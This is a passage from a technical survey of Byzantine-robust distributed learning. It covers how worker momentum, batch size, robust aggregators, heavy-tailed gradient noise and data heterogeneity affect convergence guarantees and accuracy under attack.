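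For the trimmed mean with κ = 3.85, the noise floor corresponded to a gradient norm of about 2σ. Momentum with β = 0.9 lowers this to 0.45σ, and β = 0.99 lowers it to 0.14σ, if nothing else changes. The reduction takes time to build up. After ten rounds at β = 0.99, the average covers only ten gradients, so its variance relative to the squared signal has fallen only to a tenth of the original.

A fixed β lowers the floor without removing it. To remove it, Karimireddy and colleagues let β approach 1 as the planned number of rounds T grows, so that each worker averages over roughly √T past gradients. For honest workers with identically distributed data, the average squared gradient norm is then, up to constants, at most

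√( (σ²/T)·(1/n + δ) )

which goes to zero with T. The 1/n part shrinks as more workers join, as in ordinary training, but the δ part does not. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the bracket is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so the bound needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same level, before counting the constants of the aggregation rule.

### The price is old gradients

Momentum averages gradients from points that training has already left. The average age of a gradient in the running average is β/(1 − β) rounds, which is 9 rounds for β = 0.9 and 99 for β = 0.99. How much this matters depends on the smoothness constant L and the learning rate γ. If no recent update vector was longer than M, the parameters moved at most γM per round, so a gradient that is j rounds old differs from the current one by at most L·j·γM. Averaging over ages gives

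staleness ≤ L·γ·M·β/(1 − β)

Halving the learning rate halves this bound, while raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it eleven times larger. Farhadkhani and colleagues describe the same conflict in their proof, where a larger β reduces the *drift*, the distance between honest workers' momentum vectors, but increases the *deviation* of their average from the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues balance the two by setting 1 − β = 8Lγ, which keeps the staleness below an eighth of M. The argument requires L to be finite along the trajectory, which is not always true for deep networks.

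El-Mhamdi and colleagues study how momentum changes the variance-to-norm ratio, which it can raise as well as lower. If the true gradient stays constant, momentum with β = 0.9 divides the ratio by √19, or about 4.4. If the parameters instead bounce across a narrow valley, so that the true gradient changes sign every round, the old gradients cancel much of the new one, and the ratio is about 4.4 times what it would be without momentum. If successive gradients are perpendicular, momentum leaves the ratio unchanged.

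El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured how well the current gradient agreed with earlier ones in real runs. Agreement was positive and grew for about the first dozen steps, then oscillated between positive and negative. This may partly explain why the old condition kept failing even in runs with worker momentum, although β = 0.99 could in principle have divided the ratio by 14. The researchers advise setting β as high and the learning rate as low as ordinary training allows.

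### Worker momentum in experiments

The runs that El-Mhamdi and colleagues used to measure the ratio also compared momentum at the server with momentum at the workers. On MNIST, with 12 Byzantine workers out of 51 and β = 0.9, the "A Little Is Enough" attack reduced maximum accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the server computed the momentum. The reduction was smaller when the workers computed it, and only one point with Bulyan. On CIFAR-10, with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 and β = 0.99, moving momentum to the workers raised accuracy with median aggregation by about 50 points. Gains across the study ranged from 5 to 50 points, except that worker momentum did not reliably help Krum against "Fall of Empires" when almost half the workers were Byzantine. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the learning rate fell tenfold halfway through training, and the variance-to-norm ratio visibly dropped at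 that step, as expected from the staleness argument.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested more rules and attacks, in over 1,500 settings with five seeds each. Five workers were Byzantine, out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10. With momentum at β = 0.99, the rules that met their robustness criterion came close to the accuracy of attack-free training under all four attacks. Without momentum (β = 0), some attacks did serious damage. Momentum alone was not enough, since comparative gradient elimination, which does not meet the criterion, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

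The two groups disagree about how well centred clipping works. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues, with a 20-layer residual network and 25 workers, it was the best rule in almost every test. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that β = 0.99 made it work against the "A Little Is Enough" attack but perform much worse when the Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels, though it could do well at β = 0.9. The clipping length may be part of the reason, because in theory it should shrink with the noise in the momentum vectors, so a length that suits one β need not suit another.

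### Settings that depend on σ

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean can run without an estimate of the noise, but the methods built around them often need one to follow their theorems. Farhadkhani and colleagues criticise centred clipping because its clipping length depends on σ. But the learning rate in their own theorem also depends on σ, as well as on the rule's coefficient, L and the initial distance from the lowest loss, and β depends on the learning rate. The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues sets the learning rate and β in much the same way.

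An error in σ may matter less in practice than these formulas suggest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained without momentum at clipping lengths of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, and the final accuracy hardly changed. However, at a length of 1,000, each of the 25 workers can move the server's estimate by up to 40 in one round. The attacks they ran did not exploit a badly chosen length, but a different attack might.

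Researchers usually tune by trial and error instead of using the formulas. El-Mhamdi and colleagues chose β this way, and picked the smaller of their two learning rates to minimise the damage under attack. An operator who does not know which attack to expect, or whether there is one, cannot tune this way.

### Larger batches with a fixed budget

Batch size is the other direct way to reduce σ. If the total number of gradient computations is fixed, larger batches mean fewer updates, so there should be a best size in between. Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, minimise the convergence bound of Karimireddy and colleagues under this constraint. The best batch size for each worker turns out to be proportional to

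σ^(4/3) · C^(1/3) · [cδ(1 + cδn)/(n(1 − δ))]^(1/3)

where σ now refers to a single example, C is the total number of honest gradient computations and c is a constant of the aggregation rule. The remaining factor depends on L, on n and on how far the initial loss is from the lowest one. The best size grows with the Byzantine fraction, and doubling σ raises it by a factor of 2.5. The formula thus turns σ into a recommendation, but only for someone who already knows σ.

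Yang and colleagues then trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes over the data, with eight workers and worker momentum at β = 0.9. The table shows final test accuracy in per cent without an attack and with three Byzantine workers using the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Because the number of passes is fixed, the batch size determines the number of updates.

| Batch per worker | Updates | Krum, no attack | Krum, attack | Median, no attack | Median, attack | Centred clipping, no attack | Centred clipping, attack |
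|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31,250 | 91.1 | 38.6 | 92.3 | 33.1 | 92.5 | 72.8 |
| 128 | 7,800 | 89.7 | 56.0 | 90.4 | 66.4 | 90.6 | 84.9 |
| 512 | 1,950 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| 1,024 | 980 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 85.5 | 83.7 |

All of these runs used momentum, which cut the variance to a nineteenth, but with batches of 32 the attack still brought the median down to 33%. Batches of 512 raised it by 50 points under attack and lowered it by five points when there was no attack.

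The best batch size also depends on the attack, which the formula leaves out. When the three workers instead sent −10 times their true vectors, Krum did best with the smallest batches, reaching 91.1% accuracy. Under the "Fall of Empires" attack, its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing, for every batch size. The experiment had only eight workers, so this failure does not contradict the original proof for Krum, which requires n to be at least 2f + 3, or nine workers when three are Byzantine.

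To reduce the accuracy lost with large batches, Yang and colleagues divide the aggregated momentum by its length, so that every update moves the parameters a distance equal to the learning rate. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, this raised the best accuracy by one to three percentage points, for example from 83.3% to 86.0% for the median. The learning rate and momentum their theorem prescribes for this method again depend on σ.

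### Correcting old gradients, and averaging twice

A worker can also bring its old gradients up to date. Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, do this with a method that combines two kinds of averaging. The server computes a weighted average of past parameter values and sends it to the workers, who evaluate their gradients there, so the point of evaluation moves slowly. Each worker computes two gradients on the same new example z, one at the current point xₜ and one at the previous point, and sends

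dₜ = ∇f(xₜ; z) + (1 − 1/t)·(dₜ₋₁ − ∇f(xₜ₋₁; z))

The bracket removes the example's contribution at the old point from the running average, and the first term adds its contribution at the new one. The expected squared error of dₜ falls in proportion to 1/t, whereas that of an ordinary stochastic gradient stays at σ². The momentum weights need no tuning, and the learning rate depends only on L and the number of rounds. Dahan and Levy also show that the method converges at the optimal order for learning rates across a range whose width grows like √T, while for standard momentum the range is only a constant factor wide.

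This is the clearest case of a method whose settings do not require knowing σ, although σ still determines the error that remains. However, workers must compute twice as many gradients, the loss on each individual example must be smooth, and the proof covers only convex losses on a bounded set, which excludes deep networks. Karimireddy and colleagues apply a similar correction to non-convex losses and obtain a bound that falls like T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), but they also need additional smoothness, and their momentum coefficient depends on L.

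Li, Liu and Yi (2026) use the same name for a newer, simpler method in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*. Each worker takes a running average of its gradients and then a running average of that average. They prove that this has lower variance than single momentum with the same coefficient β, and that the ratio of the two variances approaches one half as β approaches 1. At β = 0.9, double momentum reduces the variance to about 1/38 of the raw gradient's, compared with 1/19 for single momentum.

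However, the average age of the gradients also doubles, from 9 rounds to 18. Single momentum with β = 18/19 has the same average age and a variance of 1/37, so increasing β gives nearly all of the reduction without a second average. The argument for double momentum is stronger when workers compress their vectors, sending only the largest entries to save bandwidth. Compression amplifies the noise in the bound, and the second average weakens some of the terms through which it does so.

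Li and colleagues say the method needs no large batches or additional tuning. In their theorem, however, the momentum coefficient depends on σ, L, κ, the initial loss and the number of rounds, and momentum does not reduce the error proportional to κG². The experiments in the body of the paper train a logistic regression with 8 Byzantine workers out of 20, and further experiments use images. In the logistic regression, double momentum reduced the variance of honest workers' messages to about the level of an existing method with explicit variance reduction, and adding a correction for old gradients reduced it further.

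### What the number of parameters does to σ

σ² is a sum over all parameters, so it tends to grow with the network. If the noise is independent between coordinates and has standard deviation s in each, like the privacy noise above, the total spread over d parameters is

σ = s·√d

Along any single direction, however, the spread is only s. σ is 282 times s for the MNIST network with 79,510 parameters and about 1,140 times s for the CIFAR-10 network with 1.3 million. A rule that compares only distances between vectors must tolerate deviations of length s√d, because honest vectors deviate that much. A false vector with a deviation of that length in a single direction is therefore hundreds of honest standard deviations out along that direction, but not unusually far away overall.

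Some rules' coefficients also contain d. In the error bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues, where the yardstick is the largest distance between two honest vectors, the trimmed mean has the coefficient

f/(n − f) · min(2√(n − f), √d)

The coefficient grows with d only up to d = 4(n − f), which is 80 parameters with 20 honest workers. Every network in these experiments has far more. For neural networks, the coefficient is therefore constant, and a larger parameter count makes things worse only by increasing σ.

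Researchers in robust statistics have developed aggregators that exploit the gap between s and s√d. They use the covariance matrix of the received vectors. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the vectors vary most, and the corresponding eigenvector is that direction. A typical filter repeats three steps:

1. Find the direction of largest variance.
2. If the variance along it is below a threshold, stop and average the remaining vectors.
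3. Otherwise remove, or give less weight to, the vectors that lie furthest out in that direction.

This works because false vectors cannot move the mean far in any direction without increasing the variance in that direction. If a fraction δ of the vectors lies at an average distance D from the honest mean along some direction, the overall mean moves by Δ = δD, and the variance in that direction rises by at least δ(1 − δ)D² = Δ²(1 − δ)/δ. With δ = 0.1, moving the mean by 10s adds at least 900s² to a variance that should be about s². Once no direction has a variance above a threshold λ, the remaining false vectors can move the mean by at most √(λδ/(1 − δ)). For λ = s² and δ = 0.1, this limit is s/3, whatever the number of parameters. Honest vectors that the filter removed by mistake add an error of similar size.

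The guarantee depends on λ, which must be an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the honest vectors' covariance. The filter discards honest workers if λ is too low and lets false vectors through if λ is too high. Like σ, this eigenvalue depends on the data, the network and the stage of training, and the server cannot compute it directly from the received vectors because some of them are false.

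Most of the advantage also disappears when there are few workers. A covariance matrix estimated from h honest vectors in d dimensions has a largest eigenvalue close to s² only if h is much larger than d. When d is much larger than h, as in deep learning, the eigenvalue is about s²·d/h. For 20 honest workers and 1.3 million parameters this is 65,000s², so λ must be at least that high, and 5 Byzantine workers can still move the mean by about 127s. That is a ninth of the total spread of 1,140s, but still far larger than s. If the honest noise is concentrated in a few directions, the largest eigenvalue is already close to σ², and the filter gains little.

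Karimireddy and colleagues object to these aggregators because the computation they need grows with the square of d, and because better estimates of a mean may not improve training. The covariance matrix of the CIFAR-10 network would have 1.7 trillion entries, but with only 25 vectors, a server can get the matrix's nonzero eigenvalues from the 25 × 25 table of the vectors' inner products. Setting the threshold is then the harder problem. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that needs neither a precomputed threshold nor knowledge of the honest distribution. Its running time is nearly linear in the size of the input, and its error bound is nearly optimal. An operator can run it without knowing the eigenvalue, but needs the eigenvalue to calculate the bound's numerical value.

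## The shape of gradient noise: rare classes and heavy tails

A bound on the variance limits how far honest gradients lie from their mean, but distributions with the same variance can have very different shapes. The shape matters little to a plain average, which approaches the true gradient as more honest workers join. The median, the geometric median and Krum pick a point with many vectors close by. Karimireddy and colleagues call them "middle-seekers" and show that they can fail even with no Byzantine workers, because the middle of the honest gradients may be far from their mean.

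### When the mean is not in the middle

Suppose an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. Their squared error is therefore 1, while the average of 25 such values has an expected squared error of 1/25.

In this example the median is +1 as often as −1, so its errors cancel over many rounds. They stop cancelling when one value is more common. In the two-example problem above, suppose workers draw the example with gradient θ − 1 with probability 0.6 and the one with gradient θ + 1 with probability 0.4. The average gradient is θ − 0.2, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0.2. With many workers the median is almost always θ − 1, and training settles at θ = 1, where the model fits the first example perfectly and the second has almost no effect.

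A smooth distribution with a single peak can cause the same problem. Karimireddy and colleagues use the density 3/x⁴ for x of at least 1, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. Half of the values lie below 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, and a few large ones pull the mean up. If each example has the loss ½(θ − x)², the average loss is lowest at θ = 1.5. Training with the median of many workers' gradients instead settles near 1.26, and adding workers does not close the gap.

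These errors are consistent with the bounds based on κ. The median's proven κ is 4 even with f = 0, so the bound allows a squared error of four times the honest variance. The actual squared error equals the variance for the random signs and is about 8% of it for the density. The examples show that the median can have a real error floor even when nobody attacks.

### Rare digits in MNIST

To produce the same failure in a neural network, Karimireddy and colleagues made an imbalanced version of MNIST in which each digit class is half as common as the one before. The first two classes make up 75% of the data and the rarest less than 0.1%. They shuffled the data and divided it equally among 16 honest workers, which each computed gradients on one example at a time. The test set had the same imbalance.

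With the median, the geometric median or Krum, accuracy stopped rising at 75%, the combined share of the two most common classes. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, a model that recognises only two of the ten would score at most 20%. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit.

In a typical round, about eight of the 16 workers send a gradient for the most common digit, four for the second most common, and four for the other eight digits together. Gradients for the same digit resemble each other, so the rules that favor central vectors pick one near the gradients for the common digits.

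Whether the coordinate-wise median keeps a rare class's gradient depends on batch size. Suppose, as a simplified case, that one parameter has gradient −1 if a worker's batch contains the class and 0 otherwise. If more than half of the workers have no example of the class, the median is 0 and the parameter does not change. A batch of size b misses a class with share q with probability (1 − q)^b, which falls below one half when b reaches about 0.69/q. Each worker therefore needs about 70 examples per batch for the median to be more likely −1 than 0 when the class makes up 1% of the data, and about 700 when it makes up 0.1%.

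### The theorem on middle-seeking rules

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that, for any number of workers, there are convex problems with bounded variance on which the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not reach the optimum, even when no worker is Byzantine. Ordinary distributed training converges on these same problems. The theorem does not establish whether training a particular network is such a problem, or how large the error would be.

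The theorem does not cover the trimmed mean, but that rule can also be biased. It equals the plain average only when f = 0. On the density 3/x⁴, a server that trims enough to guard against 10% Byzantine workers would settle near 1.34, which is closer to the median than to the mean.

Worker momentum reduces the bias because it lowers the standard deviation, and the mean and median of any distribution are at most one standard deviation apart. With β = 0.99, this limit falls to about 7% of its original value, which may still be too much for a rare class. In the simplified case with batches of one and a class share of 0.1%, the average gradient is −0.001 and its standard deviation is 0.032. Momentum reduces the standard deviation to 0.0022, still about twice the size of the average gradient that must be detected.

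### Evidence for heavy tails

The three examples above all have finite variance. Some researchers argue that the gradient noise of language models does not, or that its variance is too large to be useful. The usual weaker assumption is that for some p between 1 and 2,

E‖g − ∇F(θ)‖^p ≤ σ^p

At p = 2, the inequality is the bounded-variance assumption. For smaller p, it allows infinite variance, and in this literature noise is heavy-tailed if the inequality holds only for some p below 2. The largest such p is roughly the tail index, and a smaller index means more extreme values. Others use "heavy-tailed" for any noise with more extreme values than a Gaussian, even if its variance is finite. *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) warns against conflating these assumptions.

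Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) provide the best-known evidence in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* They compared BERT, an early transformer language model, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs. They froze each model at initialisation and recorded the length of the noise vector for every batch in its dataset. For ResNet-50, the lengths clustered around their mean, and the estimated variance settled as the sample grew. For BERT, some lengths were far above the mean, and the variance estimate had still not settled with nearly ten million samples. BERT's noise also became more concentrated during training, while ResNet-50's hardly changed.

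A finite training set cannot produce infinite gradient variance at a fixed θ, because it contains finitely many examples, each with a finite gradient. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the variance may be finite in practice but too large to be useful. An engineer who estimates σ from a few thousand batches may then find that the next extreme batch greatly increases the estimate.

Two studies from 2026 extend the evidence to newer models. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia language model on 1.4 billion tokens of web text, and its results were consistent with a tail index of about 1.5. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* also found heavy-tailed noise in a small GPT model trained on web text, and the size of the noise grew in proportion to the gradient. This growth is a separate problem for theorems that require one fixed σ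 at every θ.

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, found large differences within a single transformer. In a language model with 287 million parameters, the estimated index was near 2 for the attention matrices, which is compatible with finite variance, but only about 1.18 to 1.27 for the output matrices of the feed-forward layers. An assumption about the whole gradient has to hold for every layer, so measuring only the attention matrices would make it look more plausible than it is.

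### The dispute over tail indices

These estimates depend heavily on the method. In 2019, Simsekli and colleagues reported heavy tails in image networks. They treated each coordinate's deviation as a separate sample of scalar noise and estimated one tail index from all the samples. Zhang and colleagues object that the noise is a single high-dimensional vector, and that an example from Simsekli and colleagues is well concentrated when treated as a vector.

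Pooling coordinates can make ordinary noise look heavy-tailed. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian in every parameter of a network, with standard deviation 1 for 99% of the parameters and 100 for the other 1%. No coordinate has a heavy tail, and the length of the whole noise vector hardly varies if there are millions of parameters. But a histogram of all the coordinates together has a narrow peak and some values hundreds of times its width away, so a tail estimate from the pooled values can wrongly indicate a heavy tail.

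This objection applies to some newer results. *Sign-Based Optimizers* uses the method of Simsekli and colleagues. Zhang and Lin also pool coordinates, and they call their estimates descriptive. They report an index of about 1.12 to 1.25 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR images, which seems to conflict with the well-concentrated noise of ResNet-50. Different estimators, networks or data could explain the conflict.

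Measuring whole vectors avoids the pooling problem but leaves few samples. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides the training data for two question-answering tasks into batches of four, giving 1,239 batches for one task and 420 for the other. At five checkpoints, it compares the lengths of the gradient errors with samples from a fitted distribution that has infinite variance. The comparison keeps only samples within the range of the observed values, so it can show that the distribution fits the observed errors but not that the variance is infinite, which depends on values beyond that range.

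### Noise or class imbalance

Zhang and colleagues studied the noise to explain why Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, trains language models better than plain stochastic gradient descent. In 2024 Kunstner and colleagues proposed another explanation, which *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) develops in a simple model. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. A language model therefore has many rare classes, and plain gradient descent learns them slowly.

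*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports evidence that class imbalance does not fully explain the gap. Adam beat gradient descent on a regression task, which has no classes. In one experiment with a vision transformer on imbalanced ImageNet data, gradient descent had a lower loss than Adam for most of training. The effect of imbalance depended on the architecture and the training settings.

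Whether a server should suppress an extreme gradient depends on what caused it. Clipping the gradient removes little of value if it is mostly noise. But a gradient from a rare class may contain most of what the model could learn about that class in this round, and a rule that discards it repeats the MNIST failure. A gradient can also be mostly noise and still contain most of the round's information about a rare class.

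Zipf's law gives an estimate of the scale of the problem in language models. Zhang and Lin trained their 287-million-parameter model with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and 491,520 tokens per step. If 16 workers shared each step equally and token frequencies followed the law exactly, about three quarters of the workers would have no example of the 10,000th most common token. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the gradient for a token's output weights into two parts. One lowers the token's predicted probability and comes from every position in the text. The other raises it and comes only from positions where that token is next. In most rounds, a coordinate-wise median would therefore tend to keep the part that lowers the probability and lose the part that raises it.

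### Guarantees without a finite variance

The inequality that defines κ remains true for heavy-tailed gradients, since any finite set of vectors has a finite variance. But a convergence theorem takes the expected value of that variance, and if the expectation is infinite, so is the error bound. Training without attackers has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues show that on the loss ½θ², a single step with infinite-variance noise makes the expected squared gradient infinite. Rare runs with enormous errors can make this expectation infinite, so a typical run may still go well.

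Most proofs deal with the problem by clipping. If E‖g‖^p is at most G^p and a worker clips its gradient to length λ, then the clipped gradient has

- a second moment of at most G^p·λ^(2−p)
- a bias of at most G^p/λ^(p−1)

With p = 1.5, G = 1 and λ = 100, the second moment limit is 10 and the bias limit is 0.1. Raising λ to 10,000 reduces the bias limit to 0.01 but increases the second moment limit to 100. Momentum does not reduce the bias, so the proofs let λ grow with the planned number of rounds.

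Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, combine clipping with robust aggregation. Each honest worker clips its gradient and adds it to its momentum. The server aggregates the momentum vectors with a robust rule and, as in the method of Yang and colleagues, divides the result by its length. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − ω, the average gradient norm over T rounds is at most of order

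[(1 + √κ)^(1/(p−1)) · (1/n + √κ)/T]^((p−1)/(3p−2)) + √κ·H

where H measures the differences between honest workers' data, and the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. The noise term vanishes as T grows, even if the variance is infinite. Because the bound holds with a stated probability for a single run, rare disastrous runs cannot make it infinite. Tao and colleagues describe it as the first guarantee of this kind for Byzantine-robust federated learning with heavy-tailed noise.

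But convergence can be very slow. The table shows how the guarantee worsens as p falls. The last column gives the clipping length, ignoring constants, that *Taming Fat-Tailed ("Heavier-Tailed'' with Potentially Infinite Variance) Noise in Federated Learning* (2022) prescribes for a run in which the workers compute a million gradients in total. That paper studies clipping without Byzantine workers.

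| p | Gradient norm falls like | Rounds needed to halve it | Clipping length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many | 32 |
| 1.5 | T^(−1/5) | 32 times as many | 250 |
| 1.2 | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many | 5,600 |

The clipping length for p = 1.2 is more than 20 times that for p = 1.5, and the estimates for transformers cover the whole range between these two values of p. An operator who is unsure can choose a low p, because noise with a finite moment of order 1.5 also has one of order 1.2, but the guarantee is then weaker.

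Tao and colleagues choose a clipping length, learning rate and momentum coefficient that together depend not only on p but also on G, L, κ, the number of rounds, the chosen probability and how much the loss will fall during the run. They also assume that G bounds the moment of the gradient itself as well as that of the noise, so the true gradient can never be longer than G. This excludes even the loss ½θ² unless θ stays within a fixed range.

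The method in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer settings. It also divides the aggregated momentum by its length, but it does not clip. The momentum coefficient depends only on the number of rounds, and the learning rate depends only on κ and a smoothness constant, so neither requires σ. But the theorem assumes bounded variance and bounds only the expected gradient norm. Bolatov and colleagues sketch how to extend the proof to p below 2 and say the learning rate and momentum would have to change.

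Tao and colleagues also compared existing robust rules on CIFAR-10, applying nearest-neighbour averaging before each rule. Krum reached 46.9% accuracy under heavy-tailed noise and 56.5% under light-tailed noise, the trimmed mean 40.3% and 48.2%, and the geometric median 39.1% and 46.4%. However, ordinary momentum training sometimes collapsed suddenly even without Byzantine workers, and a robust rule mitigated these collapses by filtering out extreme gradients from honest workers.

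### How far large batches help

One reply to these concerns is that real training uses large batches. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent gradients with finite variance is close to Gaussian. A Gaussian is symmetric, so its mean and median coincide and the median's bias disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues partly accept this argument. They say middle-seeking rules may suffice for standard image recognition with large batches, citing measurements by Zhang and colleagues on ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

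Those measurements do not fully support the claim, because they record only the length of the noise vector. In the random-sign example, the noise always has length 1, so its length is perfectly concentrated, yet the median is never right. Evidence for the median's safety would have to show that the noise is roughly symmetric in each coordinate. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so each makes up about 0.1% of the data. With 256 examples per worker, about 77% of workers have no example of a given class, and the weights specific to that class may have skewed gradients even though the dataset is balanced.

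The argument is even weaker for language models, because BERT's batch gradients had extreme lengths even after averaging within each batch. If the variance is infinite, the usual central limit theorem does not apply. For noise with tail index p, averaging b examples typically reduces the error only by a factor of about b^(1−1/p). Making the batch 1,000 times larger reduces the error 32-fold at p = 2, but only tenfold at p = 1.5 and about threefold at p = 1.2.

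## Differences between workers' data

Honest workers' gradients differ partly because of noise and partly because the workers hold different data. Momentum and larger batches average out the noise, but the differences due to data, called heterogeneity, remain in every round. Heterogeneity is normal in federated learning, where one phone's messages or one hospital's scans are rarely a random sample of everyone's.

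### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose every worker in the two-example problem above holds both examples, with gradients θ − 1 and θ + 1, and draws one at random in each round. The variance of its gradient is 1, and momentum with β = 0.9 reduces this to 1/19. Now suppose instead that half of the honest workers hold only the first example and half hold only the second. The workers no longer sample at random, so σ is zero, but the two halves send vectors that differ by 2 in every round. Their mean squared distance from the honest average is 1, with or without momentum. Larger batches don't help either, since each worker already uses all the data it has.

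Ruan and colleagues separated the two effects by training a small network on MNIST with 17 workers and no attack. When the workers' shares of the digits were very uneven and each batch had 64 examples, momentum made almost no difference, and robust rules still did noticeably worse than a plain average. When the shares were nearly even and each batch had one example, robust rules without momentum did much worse than the plain average, and worker momentum brought them to a comparable level. On CIFAR-10, with uneven shares and batches of four, momentum helped in every test, but the robust rules still did worse than the average of the honest vectors.

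Larger batches can prevent the median from failing on rare digits when all workers share one distribution, but Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found that larger batches do not fix this when workers hold different digits. They trained on an imbalanced MNIST with batches of 32 per worker and no Byzantine workers. Sorting the data by digit before dividing it among the workers lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 80.4% with the coordinate-wise median, from 98.6% to 82.6% with the geometric median and from 98.0% to 89.9% with Krum. Accuracy stayed near 98.8% with plain averaging and centred clipping.

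Every robust rule has some error of this kind. Suppose that a rule must withstand two Byzantine workers out of 20, and that 18 workers send 0 and two send 1. If the two are Byzantine, the honest workers' variance is 0, so the rule must return 0. But if all 20 workers are honest, their mean is 0.1 and their variance is 0.09, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.01, a ninth of the variance. In general, a rule that must withstand f Byzantine workers out of n cannot guarantee a squared error below f/(n − f) times the variance when all workers are honest. Ruan and colleagues point out that their convergence bounds also cover training without attackers, with a coefficient of this kind in place of κ, so heterogeneity can leave an error there too.

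### The uniform bound and the (G, B) condition

The simplest assumption about heterogeneity is a single limit for all parameter values:

(1/h) · Σ ‖∇Fᵢ(θ) − ∇F(θ)‖² ≤ G²

The divided two-example problem satisfies the uniform bound with G = 1. But *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that the bound fails even for a problem as simple as least-squares regression.

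In their example, two honest workers fit a line y = θx with the loss ½(θx − y)². One worker has the data point x = 1, y = 0, so its gradient is θ. The other has x = 0, y = 1, so its prediction doesn't depend on θ and its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is θ/2, and each worker deviates from it by θ/2. The mean squared deviation is therefore θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ grows, so no finite G can bound it.

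The (G, B) condition from the convergence theorem above avoids this problem by adding B²·‖∇F(θ)‖² to the limit G², so the disagreement can grow with the overall gradient. In the regression example, ‖∇F‖² is also θ²/4, so the condition holds everywhere with G = 0 and B = 1.

A training run visits only a limited range of θ, so one could choose a G that holds within that range, but the resulting guarantee may be very weak. Suppose that 18 honest workers hold nine copies of each data point, two other workers are Byzantine, and a run starts at θ = 100 and never moves further from zero. The spread at the start is 2,500, so G must be 50. With the trimmed mean, whose proven κ is 0.84 here, the floor κG² is about 2,110, which corresponds to a gradient of length 46. The gradient at the start has length 50, so the theorem guarantees almost no progress. With G = 0 and B = 1, the floor is zero. The theorem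 that Allouah and colleagues prove for exact gradients requires κB² < 1. This condition holds, so the theorem guarantees that the gradient goes to zero.

At a stationary point of F, the term with B disappears, so G² must be at least the average squared length of the honest workers' gradients there. G can therefore be zero only if every stationary point of the average loss is also stationary for each honest worker. Elsewhere, B limits how far the workers' gradients can cancel. If h honest workers send perpendicular gradients of equal length ℓ, their average has squared length ℓ²/h, and the spread around that average is h − 1 times its squared length. If G = 0, B² must then be at least h − 1.

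The two constants are not unique, because a larger B often permits a smaller G. A value of B therefore means little without the corresponding G.

### A breakdown point below one half

If half of the workers are Byzantine, no method can give a useful guarantee, since the server cannot tell which half is honest. Allouah and colleagues prove that under the (G, B) condition, with G above zero, this happens earlier. Once the Byzantine fraction f/n reaches

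1/(2 + B²)

no method can guarantee any finite error on all problems that satisfy the condition. The result also covers methods that remember what each worker sent in the past, and it already holds for quadratic losses.

The proof uses two cases that look the same to the server. Take 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, with B² = 8 and G = 1. The workers behave as if they had these losses:

- two workers, the "far pair", have the loss (9/2)(θ − z)², which is lowest at a distant point z
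- 16 workers have the loss θ²/(2K), which is nearly flat when K is large
- two workers, the "near pair", have the loss (9/2)θ², which is lowest at 0

If the near pair is Byzantine, the honest average loss is lowest very close to z, because the 16 flat losses barely affect where the minimum lies. If instead the far pair is Byzantine and follows the training procedure faithfully on an invented loss, the honest average loss is lowest at 0. The server receives identical vectors in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which lies at least about z/2 from one of the two minima.

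The distance z can be arbitrarily large. The proof sets K = 14,400 for z = 10, which forces an excess loss of about 12.5 in one of the cases. With K = 1,440,000, z is 100 and the excess loss is about 1,250. G does not prevent this, because the flat losses have tiny gradients near the honest minimum.

A value of B² = 8 is just large enough to allow this. When the flat losses contribute almost nothing, only two of the 18 honest workers have a noticeable gradient g. The average gradient is then g/9, and the average squared length is g²/9. The spread is g²/9 − g²/81, which is eight times the squared length of the average gradient. For general n and f this ratio is (n − 2f)/f, and setting B² equal to it gives the formula for the breakdown point.

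If B² is below 8, the 16 losses cannot be so flat, which limits K and therefore z. Some error remains, however. For any method there is a problem on which the squared gradient length at the end is at least

¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

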